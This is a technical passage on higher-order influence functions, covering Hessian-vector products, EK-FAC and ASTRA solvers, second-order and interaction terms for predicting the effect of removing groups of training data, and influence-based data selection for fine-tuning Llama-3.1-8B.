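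Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilized Higher-Order Influence Functions*, estimate $G$ from the same patients they use for the correction. Leverage helps explain why this is more stable than using separate samples. A patient who contributes to the estimated matrix has a leverage of at most 1, however close the matrix is to being singular. The leverage of a patient outside that sample has no upper limit, so a single patient can make the correction enormous. In a third-order simulation with 250 runs, the separate-sample estimator broke down as $k/n$ grew. The new estimator stayed stable with $k$ close to $n$, and up to $k/n = 0.7$ its error was close to that of an estimator that used the true matrix.

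Using the same sample also simplifies the third-order term, which would normally average over triples of patients. The deviations from the estimated matrix sum to zero over the sample, so the term reduces to averages over pairs.

The 2019 paper had proposed second- and third-order versions of this estimator without a proof. The 2026 theorem establishes a normal limit and an error of size $n^{-1/2}$ when $k$ is at most a constant times $n/\log^3 n$. This condition is much stricter than the simulation suggests is necessary. With 10,000 patients and a constant of 1, it allows only about 13 functions. The theorem's target is also the projected quantity, so it does not cover the truncation bias. A larger set of simulations is still to come.

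### How this differs from derivatives of a trained model

In machine-learning papers, a "second-order influence function" is a second derivative with respect to data weights, and researchers can check its predictions by retraining the model. The semiparametric version estimates how far a number is from its true population value, which retraining on the same data cannot reveal. Its central matrix, $G$, contains average products of chosen functions of the covariates and is not the Hessian of a training loss. The parameters of a neural network used to fit $\hat b$ do not appear in the formula.

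In the 2019 simulation, for example, the first-order estimator is a plain average once the fitted function is fixed. Removing one of the 5,000 observations typically changes it by about 0.0002, and the first-order formula in data weights predicts this change to within one part in 5,000. Higher-order terms in the data weights would make the prediction exact but leave the estimate's error of 0.229 unchanged.

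## 2017 onward: what the terms cost to compute for a neural network

In 2017, Koh and Liang applied the first-order formula to neural networks without factorising the Hessian, a step that the recursion for later terms relies on. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes 4 terabytes, and factorising the matrix takes about $10^{18}$ operations. Second-order terms can avoid the factorisation in the same way, but each group of removed examples then needs its own calculation, and errors in the inverse Hessian affect the result more.

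### Hessian-vector products

The predicted effect of removing example $i$ on a target $f$ is $\frac1n\nabla f^\top H^{-1}g_i$. Koh and Liang apply the inverse Hessian to the target's gradient rather than to each training gradient. They solve

$$Hs = \nabla f$$

once for each test example, and the prediction for every training example is then just the dot product $s^\top g_i/n$. With $d$ parameters, all $n$ dot products take about $nd$ operations. Building and inverting the Hessian would take about $nd^2 + d^3$.

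Solving for $s$ requires only products of $H$ with known vectors. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \frac{d}{dr}\,\nabla L(\hat\theta + rv)\Big|_{r=0}.$$

Automatic differentiation can calculate the product of the Hessian and a vector $v$ in about the time it takes to calculate a gradient, using a method Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994. This method doesn't need to form the Hessian. In least squares, the Hessian of one example's loss is $xx^\top$, so its product with $v$ is $x$ multiplied by the number $x^\top v$. With a million parameters, that takes two million multiplications instead of $10^{12}$.

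### Iterative solvers

One way to find $s$ is conjugate gradients, a standard method for minimising the quadratic function $\frac12 s^\top Hs - s^\top\nabla f$. It needs $d$ steps for an exact answer and usually far fewer for a good one, but every step passes through the whole training set. Koh and Liang found a random method much faster. It repeats the update

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha\,(Hs_k - \nabla f),$$

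where $\alpha$ is a step size, and estimates $Hs_k$ at each iteration from a single random example or a small batch. At the solution the bracket is zero, so on average the update leaves $s$ unchanged.

They tested it on a classifier for handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training examples. Averaging ten runs of 5,000 iterations each gave accurate predictions. A single run used less than a tenth of the training set and gave noisier estimates, but it still found the most influential examples.

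The iteration converges much more slowly along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Each iteration multiplies the error along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1-\alpha c$. Suppose the largest curvature and the step size $\alpha$ are both 1, and $s$ starts at zero. After ten iterations, $s$ has reached 99.9% of its final value along a direction of curvature 0.5. Reaching 99% takes 459 iterations at a curvature of 0.01 and about 4,600 at 0.001.

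Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping after $J$ iterations has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. In the example, the answer after 100 iterations is still more than a third too small along the direction of curvature 0.01, but essentially exact along the steep directions.

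### How EK-FAC works

EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's output but treats the output as linear in the parameters. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this matrix equals the Hessian if the output is linear in the parameters, or if the model fits the training data with no residual error. The Gauss–Newton matrix never has negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

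The next simplification is to ignore interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Let $a$ be the vector of inputs to a layer, and $b$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, calculated with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The gradient with respect to the layer's weights is the matrix $ba^\top$, so the layer's block is the average of

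$$(aa^\top)\otimes(bb^\top).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

An older method, K-FAC, replaces this average of products with the product of the averages, $A\otimes B$. Its inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$, so multiplying the inverse by a gradient matrix $V$ gives $B^{-1}VA^{-1}$. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $B$ have a million each. Inverting $A$ and $B$ takes about $10^9$ operations each, compared with about $10^{18}$ for the full block.

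The product of two averages can differ a lot from the average of the products. If a layer has one weight, and $a$ and $b$ are both 2 for half of the examples and both 0 for the other half, the average of $a^2b^2$ is 8. The averages of $a^2$ and $b^2$ are each 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 4.

EK-FAC corrects this error. It keeps the principal directions of $A\otimes B$ but estimates the variance of the gradient along each one directly from the data, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. For the single weight, this gives the correct value of 8. In the layer with a million weights, K-FAC constructs a million curvatures from 2,000 numbers, while EK-FAC estimates each one from the data. The directions are still approximate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the correction noticeably improved their results for diffusion models, which generate images.

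For a fixed number of layers, EK-FAC needs memory proportional to the number of parameters. This has made first-order influence functions feasible for language models with billions of parameters.

### Improved solvers

More computing time does not make EK-FAC more accurate, because its simplifications remain. The iterative solver does become more accurate, but slowly. Wang and colleagues combine them in a method called ASTRA. Its update is

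$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha P^{-1}\big((G+\lambda I)s_k - \nabla f\big),$$

where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix and $P$ is the damped EK-FAC approximation to it. If $s$ starts at zero and $\alpha$ is 1, the first iteration gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later iterations correct it.

The speed now depends on how the true curvature compares with EK-FAC's estimate, no longer on whether the direction is flat. If the true curvature is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.008, each full step reverses the error's sign and shrinks it to a quarter of its size, so 0.1% remains after five steps. Wang and colleagues used random batches and a step size of 0.01, and the method still usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

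ASTRA and EK-FAC were tested by comparing their predictions with the results of retraining on random halves of the data. For a convolutional network that classifies small photographs, predictions averaged over several trained models had a correlation of 0.6 with the retraining results under ASTRA and 0.25 under EK-FAC. The gap was especially large for this network because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers. Restricting the solution to the steeper directions made the predictions worse, so the flat directions contain useful information, although they are the hardest to compute.

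*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reports that a more faithful Hessian improves influence scores. The alternative that takes the least compute is to replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which makes influence a measure of similarity between the training and test gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues include this option in their comparison and suggest that it may work better than expected. It can also be justified without reference to the Hessian, since a small gradient step on a training example lowers the test loss in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients.

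The evidence is mixed on whether correcting for curvature helps. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful. But Wang and colleagues cite published comparisons in which plain dot products did better than influence functions computed with the iterative solver, so a poor solution for $s$ can apparently be worse than no correction.

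### What the second-order term requires for one group

With a million parameters, the array of third derivatives has $10^{18}$ entries, or 4 exabytes of data. As in the general recursion, though, the second-order term uses the array only through its product with $u_1$, the first-order change in the parameters. To remove a known group of $m$ examples, a program needs to:

1. add up the $m$ gradients and solve $Hu_1 = \frac1n\sum g_i$
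2. multiply the Hessian of each removed example by $u_1$, which takes $m$ Hessian-vector products
3. compute $\nabla^3L[u_1,u_1]$, which is the second derivative of the gradient along $u_1$, in a pass through the full training set
4. combine these vectors and solve with $H$ a second time.

Step 3 differentiates a Hessian-vector product once more in the same direction. Giordano and colleagues note that each such nesting multiplies the running time by a constant.

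If only one target $f$ matters, step 4 is unnecessary, because the solution $s$ for that target satisfies $s^\top = \nabla f^\top H^{-1}$. The target's curvature adds the term $\frac12u_1^\top\nabla^2f\,u_1$, which takes one more Hessian-vector product.

The second-order term still takes much more computation than the first-order term when there are many groups. The first-order term takes one solve per target, after which the prediction for any group is a sum of numbers already computed. The second-order term adds a solve for $u_1$ and a pass through the data for each group. For 100 targets and 1,000 groups, that is 1,100 solves and 1,000 passes instead of 100 solves. Storing $H^{-1}g_i$ for every training example would avoid the solve for each group, but with 50,000 examples and a million parameters this takes 50,000 solves and 200 gigabytes.

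With a small model, these extra solves take little compute because they reuse one factorisation. A large network has no such factorisation, so each solve requires a new run of an iterative method. EK-FAC provides reusable factors, but their approximation error affects every order of the expansion.

### A full table of pairs

The second-order effect of removing a group is a sum over pairs of its members. Write $v_i = \frac1nH^{-1}g_i$ for the first-order effect of removing example $i$ on the parameters. The contribution of the pair $(i,j)$ to the change in the target is

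$$q_{ij} = \frac1n\,s^\top\nabla^2\ell_i\,v_j \;-\; \tfrac12\nabla^3L[s,v_i,v_j] \;+\; \tfrac12\,v_i^\top\nabla^2f\,v_j.$$

For a known group, a program can add up the $v_i$ before multiplying, so it doesn't need the individual pairs. A group of 1,000 examples has about 500,000 pairs but requires only one pass through the training set.

The pairwise terms matter for finding the group of training examples with the largest joint effect. With 50,000 training examples, there are about 1.25 billion pairs for each target, and computing their terms at one microsecond each would take 21 minutes. With a billion training examples, it would take about 16,000 years, while the billion first-order terms would take 17 minutes.

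### Why errors grow with the order

The inverse Hessian appears once in $u_1$. It appears three times in the part of the second-order term that contains third derivatives, once in each copy of $u_1$ and once in the final solve. It appears twice in the part that contains the change in the Hessian. Each further order raises the maximum number of appearances by two, so the third-order term contains up to five.

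A direction of curvature $c$ can therefore contribute up to $1/c$ to the first-order term and up to $1/c^3$ to the second-order term, multiplied by the relevant derivatives. The last column of the table shows how much underestimating the curvature by 20% inflates each term.

| Term | Factors of $H^{-1}$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.01$ | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1 | 10 | 100 | 25% |
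| Second-order, change in Hessian | 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 56% |
| Second-order, third derivatives | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 95% |
| Third-order, leading part | 5 | 100,000 | $10^{10}$ | 205% |

The figures for the two curvatures are worst cases. A flat direction contributes nothing if the removed gradients have no component along it, and the largest factors arise only if the third derivative is also large in that direction.

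Suppose a model has one parameter, its loss has third derivative 1, and removing some data changes the slope by 0.001 without changing the curvature. If the curvature is 0.1, the first-order prediction of the parameter's movement is 0.01 and the second-order term is $-0.0005$. Their sum, 0.0095, is almost exactly the true movement. If the curvature is 0.01, the minimum is still regular, but the first-order prediction is 0.1 and the second-order term is $-0.5$. The true movement is 0.036, so the first-order prediction is almost three times too large. Adding the second-order term changes the prediction to $-0.4$, which is much worse.

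Damping limits this growth, but it shrinks later terms more than earlier ones. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a direction of curvature 0.01 has a damped curvature of 0.02. This halves the direction's contribution to the first-order term and divides its largest possible contribution to the second-order term by eight. A damping value that works well for first-order predictions may therefore remove most of the second-order term, and it also changes what the prediction means.

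An error in EK-FAC is amplified in the same way. If it estimates half the true curvature along some direction, the first-order contribution doubles and the leading second-order contribution grows eightfold. Discarding or heavily damping the flat directions would limit this amplification but, according to the results of Wang and colleagues, would also discard information that improves first-order predictions.

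### Dropping the third derivatives

A common shortcut keeps only the part of the second-order term that comes from the change in the Hessian, $-H^{-1}\Delta H\,u_1$. This avoids differentiating the loss a third time and making the extra pass through the training set. It also removes one factor of the inverse Hessian, so the largest contribution from a direction of curvature 0.01 falls from 1,000,000 to 10,000.

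The shortcut is exact when the loss is quadratic in the parameters, as in least squares with a linear model. Using squared loss does not by itself make the shortcut exact. If a network multiplies its input by one weight $a$ and then by another weight $b$, its loss on the input 1 with label 1 is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Differentiating twice with respect to $a$ and once with respect to $b$ gives $2b$, which is not zero unless $b$ is. In the earlier count example, the third derivative accounted for more than two thirds of the second-order term.

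For squared loss, the shortcut works well with the Gauss–Newton matrix. Treating the network's output as linear in the parameters makes the loss quadratic, so the third derivatives that the shortcut drops are zero. The resulting series is correct for the linearised network, provided that the removed examples' Hessians use the same approximation. Its accuracy for the original network depends on how far removing the examples moves the parameters.

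### What automatic differentiation misses at a kink

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged, so their output has a kink at zero. Automatic differentiation uses the formula for whichever side of the kink the input is on, so the derivatives it computes don't show how close the kink is.

The loss $\frac12\theta^2 + \max(0,\theta-0.1)$ has its minimum at zero. If removing some data adds $-0.3\,\theta$ to it, the derivatives at zero predict that the minimum will move to 0.3. But the max term adds a slope of 1 beyond 0.1, so the minimum stops at 0.1. The later terms of the series are all zero because the loss is exactly quadratic below 0.1, so computing them would not correct the error or reveal it.

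Koh and Liang's experiment with the hinge loss is the closest test of this problem, although it used a linear classifier rather than a ReLU network. They replaced $\max(0,z)$ with the smooth function

$$t\log(1+e^{z/t}),$$

where a smaller $t$ gives a sharper bend. The correlation of 0.95 mentioned earlier was for $t = 0.001$, and it was still 0.91 for $t=0.1$. They proposed using such replacements for other models that are not differentiable.

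This remedy is less promising at second order. The second derivative of the smooth function can reach $1/(4t)$, and the third can reach about $0.1/t^2$. These maxima are 250 and about 96,000 for $t=0.001$, and 2.5 and about 10 for $t=0.1$. A bend sharp enough to approximate the kink therefore has very large third derivatives. Koh and Liang avoided the problem in their convolutional network by using tanh, which is smooth, instead of ReLU.

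### The discriminative jackknife and what followed

An early use of higher-order terms for neural networks was to estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. In *Discriminative Jackknife*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020) wanted intervals that contain the true value with a chosen frequency and are wider where the model is less reliable. They used the series to avoid retraining the network once for each left-out training point, as JAWS later did.

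For each training point, their algorithm estimates the parameters of a network trained without it. It then calculates that network's absolute error on the omitted point and the network's prediction for the new input. Subtracting the error from the prediction gives a lower value, and adding it gives an upper value. For a target coverage of 90%, the interval runs from about the 10th percentile of the lower values to about the 90th percentile of the upper values.

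Their second-order formula leaves out the third derivatives. For higher orders, they proposed a recursion that approximates the higher derivatives one coordinate at a time and solves for the inverse Hessian with random samples. The printed algorithm also contains a sign error. It subtracts every term, but removing a point corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the second-order term, which contains $\epsilon^2$, should keep its sign.

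In a one-dimensional test with a two-layer network of 100 hidden units, the first-order intervals had the same width everywhere. Adding the second-order term made them wider where training points were scarce. Alaa and van der Schaar then tested similar networks with tanh units on four standard regression data sets:

| Data set | Coverage (target 90%) | Score for detecting large errors | Best score of another method |
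|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 95.9% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Housing | 99.8% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Energy | 98.1% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Kin8nm | 93.8% | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The score measures how well the width of an interval identifies the predictions with the largest errors, and 1 is perfect. The method reached its coverage target on every data set, while an ensemble of networks never covered more than 23.6% of the true values. The method was less impressive at detecting large errors, where another method did better on three of the four data sets. These results don't isolate the benefit of the second-order term, since the comparison doesn't include a first-order version of the method. The theoretical guarantee is for 80% coverage at a 90% target and assumes infinitely many terms, so it depends on the series converging to the retrained networks.

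Alaa and van der Schaar considered scale the main limitation, because the computation grows with the number of training points and the number of parameters. For JAWS, Prinster and colleagues kept the third derivatives and tested orders one to three. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 25 units on 200 points. These networks had roughly 180 to 2,500 parameters, few enough to store the whole Hessian.

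At this size, the later terms took little time to compute. Retraining took between 59 minutes and 1 hour 27 minutes, depending on the data set. The first-order approximation took 1 to 8 seconds, the second-order one 3 to 14 seconds, and the third-order one 11 to 23 seconds.

For stability, Prinster and colleagues penalized large weights and tuned the penalty separately for each data set. They included the penalty partly because Basu and colleagues had found first-order influence unreliable without one. They also damped the Hessian until its smallest eigenvalue was at least 0.5. A direction can then contribute a factor of at most 2 to the first-order term, 8 to the leading part of the second-order term and 32 to the leading part of the third-order term.

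## 2019 onward: do second-order terms predict the removal of groups?

When one example is removed from a large data set, the second-order term in the data weights is usually too small to matter. Removing a group changes the weights much more, so groups are the natural test of whether second-order terms are useful. The first-order formula also cannot account for group members that duplicate one another, because it adds up the effects of removing each member separately.

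### Why duplicates break additivity

Suppose only four training examples contain a certain word. They are identical, with label 1, and the model's prediction for each is a single weight $\theta$. With a squared loss of $\frac12(1-\theta)^2$ per example and a penalty of $\frac12\theta^2$, training minimises $2(1-\theta)^2 + \frac12\theta^2$, which gives $\theta = 0.8$.

Removing one of the four examples lowers the weight by only 0.05, because the other three keep it near its old value. Removing all four lowers it by 0.8, which is 16 times as much. The first-order formula predicts a drop of 0.04 for each example, or 0.16 for the group. Even adding up the exact effects of the four single removals would give only 0.2.

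Adding four more copies raises the weight from 0.8 to 0.889, a gain of 0.089, while the first-order prediction is again 0.16. First-order influence therefore overestimates the effect of adding more duplicates, although it underestimates the effect of removing the existing ones.

### Large errors but good rankings in logistic regression

Koh and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They trained logistic regression models on five data sets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits, and tried to make the first-order formula fail. For each data set they built about 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random. In others, the members shared a feature value, came from the same cluster or class, or all had a strong influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group.

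The predicted effects were often far too small, but they ranked the groups almost correctly. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only order, was between 0.89 and 0.99. The predictions did not underestimate the effect for groups whose removal should lower the test loss. The curvature of the loss would explain this difference. A convex loss lies above its tangent line, so increases are larger than the linear prediction and decreases are smaller.

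The rankings also held for groups that arose naturally. In a data set of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86. The formula predicted that the model would do better without the 35,000 examples written by the most prolific worker, and retraining confirmed this.

Koh and colleagues also computed the Newton step for each group, and it matched retraining closely on most of the data sets. The first-order formula's error therefore came mainly from omitting the change in the Hessian, which the Newton step includes.

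They could prove little about the rankings, though. If a group consists of $m$ identical copies, each with leverage $h$, its Newton step is the first-order prediction divided by $1-mh$, as in least squares, so the two have the same sign, but the factor can differ greatly between groups. For groups of different examples, even the signs can differ. In an artificial data set of 120 points with 60 features, they found pairs of training points and a test point for which the two predictions were uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. Why the two were so much better correlated on real data remained an open question.

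### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects part of the first-order error while keeping the estimate additive over examples. It computes a Newton step for removing each example by itself and sums these steps. In logistic regression, this amounts to dividing each example's first-order influence by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is its leverage, so it takes almost no extra computation.

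They compared the two methods on five classifiers for images, sounds and emails, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled predictions were much closer to the retraining results in every comparison, although they were still noticeably inaccurate for the sounds. Their advantage grew as the number of examples fell towards the number of features, and it disappeared under a strong penalty, which reduces every example's leverage.

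Rescaling accounts for the leverage of each example but not for the overlap between examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the gap between their prediction and the group's Newton step, which grows with the square of the number of removed examples and with the largest overlap between any two of them. For least squares with normally distributed features, they estimate that the method is accurate for groups much smaller than $n/\sqrt d$. With 9,600 examples and 2,048 features, as in two of their image data sets, that threshold is 212 examples, or about 2% of the data, up to constants and logarithms.

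Near-duplicates have a large overlap, so the guarantee is weak for them. In the example with four copies, each copy has a leverage of 0.2. Rescaling raises the predicted drop from 0.16 to 0.2, a quarter of the true value.

### A second-order term for the change in parameters

Basu and colleagues gave up additivity and kept the second power of the weight change. Let $p$ be the fraction of the data in the group, $H_U$ the average Hessian of its members, and $u = \frac1n H^{-1}\sum g_i$ the ordinary first-order prediction for removing it. Their prediction for the change in the parameters is

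$$\frac{1}{1-p}\,u \;-\; \frac{p}{(1-p)^2}\left(I - H^{-1}H_U\right)u.$$

The factor $1/(1-p)$ appears because the total weight is held constant. The second-order term depends on how the group's curvature, $H_U$, compares with that of the whole data set, $H$, and is zero when the two are equal. If the group has more than its share of the curvature in the direction of $u$, the term makes the predicted movement larger, because the remaining examples constrain the model less in that direction.

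The signs need care. As printed, their main theorem adds the two terms with the signs for doubling the group's weight. Removal reverses the sign of the first-order term but not of the second-order one. Their later formula for selecting influential groups has the correct signs. In the notation above it is

$$\frac{1-2p}{(1-p)^2}\,u \;+\; \frac{p}{(1-p)^2}\,H^{-1}H_U\,u,$$

which equals the previous expression. The part with $H_U$ is a sum over pairs, in which the Hessian of one removed example multiplies the first-order effect of another. When the group is half the data, the additive part vanishes and the whole prediction comes from the pairs.

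The formula can be checked on the sample mean, where every example has the same Hessian and the formula reduces to $u/(1-p)$. In the earlier case, the five points removed from the ten average 9 above the mean, so $u$ is $-4.5$ and the formula gives the correct change of $-9$.

The formula leaves out the part with the third derivatives of the loss, which is

$$-\frac{1}{2(1-p)^2}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla^3L[u,u].$$

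For logistic regression, Basu and colleagues relied on their experiments to justify the omission.

### How well it predicted retraining

Most of those experiments used logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Across the experiments, the groups ranged from 1.6% to 60% of the training data. For each group size, the researchers removed each of 500 groups in turn, retrained the model, and measured the effect on a test image that the original model had misclassified. They repeated this ten times and reported the average Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects, which measures how close their relation is to a straight line.

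For small random groups, the second-order term made little difference. When the group exceeded 36% of the data, the term almost always raised the correlation by more than 40%, and at half the data by more than 55%. For groups of images from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. Each second-order prediction took about 28 seconds instead of 17.

All the groups in one comparison were the same size, so the factor $1/(1-p)$ multiplied every prediction equally and could not have affected the correlation. The improvement must have come from the differences in curvature between groups, which the second-order term adds.

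Basu and colleagues tested the first- and second-order formulas on a small neural network with two hidden layers, using damping of 0.01 and removing between 10% and 50% of the MNIST training data. Both formulas underestimated the effects, and neither formula's estimates correlated significantly with the results of retraining. Adding the second-order term improved the correlation only marginally.

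They also used their formula to search an artificial data set for the most influential group, and found groups with higher scores than those made by picking the examples with the highest individual influence. But they calculated those scores with the same second-order formula and did not retrain the model, so the experiment does not establish that removing the selected groups actually has a larger effect.

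### Expanding the target function instead

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, leave the change in parameters at first order and take the curvature of the target function into account. With $v_i = \frac1n H^{-1}g_i$ as before, their prediction for the change in the target $f$ is

$$\sum_i \nabla f^\top v_i \;+\; \frac12\sum_i\sum_j v_i^\top\,\nabla^2 f\,v_j.$$

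The first sum is the ordinary influence function. Each term of the double sum is positive if its two removed examples change the parameters in similar directions and the target curves upward there.

For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the interaction between two examples is

$$v_i^\top\,\nabla^2f\,v_j = \frac{1}{n^2}\,(\sigma_i - y_i)(\sigma_j - y_j)\;x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = H^{-1}\,\nabla^2f\,H^{-1},$$

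where $\sigma_i$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ has the label 1. The factor $x_i^\top M x_j$ measures how similar the inputs are. The other two factors are the prediction errors, which have the same sign if the labels agree and opposite signs if they differ.

Two similar examples with the same label therefore have a positive interaction. Adding both to the training data lowers the test loss by less than the sum of their separate effects, because they provide much the same information. If their labels differ, the interaction is negative, and adding both lowers the loss by more than that sum, because together they determine where the boundary between the classes lies. In image data sets, Heo and colleagues found the lowest average interactions between classes that look alike and the highest within a single class.

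They tested the formula by retraining in six settings:

- logistic regression on MNIST
- small neural networks on MNIST, on images of clothing, and on two regression data sets, one about the strength of concrete and the other about Parkinson's disease
- ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on small colour photographs.

In each setting, they formed 50 groups, each made up of a random example and the examples whose model outputs were most similar to its own. Each group contained 400 examples, or 100 for the small concrete data set. After removing a group, they retrained from scratch and measured the change in average test loss. They used the exact Hessian for logistic regression and EK-FAC with damping of 0.01 for the networks.

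The rank correlation between first-order influence and retraining was strong on MNIST but close to zero in the harder settings. Adding the interaction term gave the best result in all six settings and raised the correlation by as much as 0.67. With only 50 groups, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.14, so small differences mean little, but a gain of 0.67 is far too large to be due to chance. Adding Basu and colleagues' term to first-order influence gave unstable results.

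### The two halves of one second derivative

The two second-order terms do not compete, because they come from different parts of the same derivative. As the weights move from their old values to the new ones, the second derivative of the target is

$$\nabla f^\top u_2 \;+\; u_1^\top\,\nabla^2f\,u_1,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the first and second derivatives of the fitted parameters. Basu and colleagues keep the part with $u_2$, without its third derivatives, and Heo and colleagues keep the other. In 2019, Koh and colleagues had already split the gap between the influence function and the Newton step into an error from the change in the Hessian and an error from the curvature of the target.

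The part of Basu and colleagues' formula that contains $H_U$ is a sum over pairs of examples, and they used it that way in their search for influential groups. Heo and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that the formula lacks a comparable pairwise structure. Its pairs are harder to interpret, however, because the two examples in each pair play different roles.

The four identical examples show how much each formula recovers. The target is the loss $\frac12(1-\theta)^2$ on a test example with the same word and label, and we assume the data set is large enough that the adjustment of the other weights is negligible.

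| Method | Change in $\theta$ | Change in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| First-order influence | $-0.16$ | 0.032 |
| Rescaled influence | $-0.20$ | 0.040 |
| First-order plus interaction term of Heo and colleagues | $-0.16$ | 0.045 |
| First-order plus second-order term of Basu and colleagues | $-0.288$ | 0.058 |
| First-order plus both terms | $-0.288$ | 0.070 |
| Newton step, put into the loss | $-0.80$ | 0.480 |
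| Retraining | $-0.80$ | 0.480 |

Both terms move the prediction in the right direction, but together they recover only 15% of the true effect. The group provides four fifths of the curvature, so the true change in $\theta$ is five times the first-order change. The interaction term contains the square of the first-order change, so it is 25 times too small.

Koh and colleagues suggested another way to handle a curved target: calculate the first-order change in the parameters, apply it, and evaluate the target at the new parameters. In this example that also gives 0.045, because the loss is quadratic. In general, this method includes all of the target's curvature, but it requires a separate evaluation for every group.

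Heo and colleagues found that adding the term of Basu and colleagues to their own either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially, even though each formula leaves out what the other includes.

### Why did the combination not help?

Heo and colleagues attribute this to ill-conditioning. In a non-convex model, the fitted parameters may not change smoothly with the data weights, so their second derivative can be unreliable. The test loss, by contrast, is a smooth function of the parameters.

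This explanation is incomplete. If the parameters do not change smoothly, their first derivative is unreliable too, and the interaction term contains it twice. One of the experiments also counts against this explanation. More damping should have helped if nearly flat directions had caused the instability, but when Heo and colleagues varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 for a small network on MNIST, first-order influence plus Basu and colleagues' term became less accurate at the higher values.

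Errors in the approximate Hessian are a more specific possibility. In a convex model with an exact Hessian, the removed examples cannot supply more than the total curvature, but EK-FAC does not guarantee this. Suppose a group supplies half of the curvature in some direction, and EK-FAC underestimates the total there by a factor of ten. The group then appears to supply five times the total, and Basu and colleagues' term becomes five times as large as the first-order prediction instead of half as large. The interaction term also contains two approximate inverses, but if the target curves upward, the term stays positive regardless of the error, so it may still rank the groups well.

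The missing third derivatives are another candidate. They are unlikely to matter much for logistic regression, because the Newton step also omits them and was usually accurate in Koh and colleagues' experiments. They may matter more for neural networks, but neither Basu and colleagues nor Heo and colleagues included them in their network experiments, so it is unclear whether the complete second-order term would have done better.

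The choice of target probably matters too. The first-order prediction and Basu and colleagues' term are both proportional to the target's gradient, while the interaction term is not. Heo and colleagues used the average test loss as their target. If the test data resemble the training data and the model has not overfitted, the gradient of this loss is close to that of the training loss, which is zero at a minimum if there is no penalty. In the example with four copies, changing the test label to 0.8 makes the target's gradient exactly zero. First-order influence and Basu and colleagues' term then both predict no change, while the interaction term predicts an increase of 0.013. The true increase is 0.32.

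A small gradient would explain why first-order influence ranked some groups no better than chance, and why Basu and colleagues' term often changed nothing. It would also help reconcile the two sets of results, since Basu and colleagues measured the loss on a single misclassified image, where the gradient is large. But a term that is always small cannot make a ranking much worse, so the substantial drops need another cause, such as errors in EK-FAC. Testing both terms on the same networks, once with the average loss and once with single misclassified examples, would help separate these explanations.

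### Choosing training data for a language model

The interaction term also gives a way to choose new training data. Heo and colleagues start with an empty selection and repeatedly add the example that most reduces the predicted loss. Examples that resemble those already selected have a positive interaction with them, so their predicted benefit is smaller.

They first applied this to pools of 5,000 images. Models trained on the images with the highest first-order influence were worse than models trained on a random selection, because most of the selected images came from a few classes. Adding Basu and colleagues' term helped, but usually not enough to match random selection. With the interaction term, the selections were about as varied as random ones and produced better models at every size.

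They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, choosing the 5% separately for each of seven tasks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The scores below are percentages, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Selection method | Average of seven tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.00 | 46.75 |
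| First-order influence | 57.31 | 19.35 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 61.17 | 41.83 |
| Hidden-state similarity (RDS+) | 61.09 | 58.44 |
| Text similarity (NV-Embed) | 61.82 | 57.97 |
| Influence with interaction term | 66.85 | 52.69 |

Selection with the interaction term scored best on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all seven. Choosing by text or hidden-state similarity worked better on GSM8K, perhaps because its problems are so alike that picking the most similar examples in the pool helps. The interaction term added about 50 seconds of computation per task to a procedure that took 31 GPU-hours in total.

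First-order influence used the same gradients and starting model, so the gain of 9.5 points comes from taking interactions into account. The gain does not show that the formula accurately predicted the effect of each selection, because the formula describes adding examples to existing training data, whereas the final models were fine-tuned from the original Llama model on the selected examples alone. Of the other methods, only random selection encouraged variety, so a simpler rule against choosing similar examples might have achieved some of the same gain.

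### Do the missing terms change rankings?

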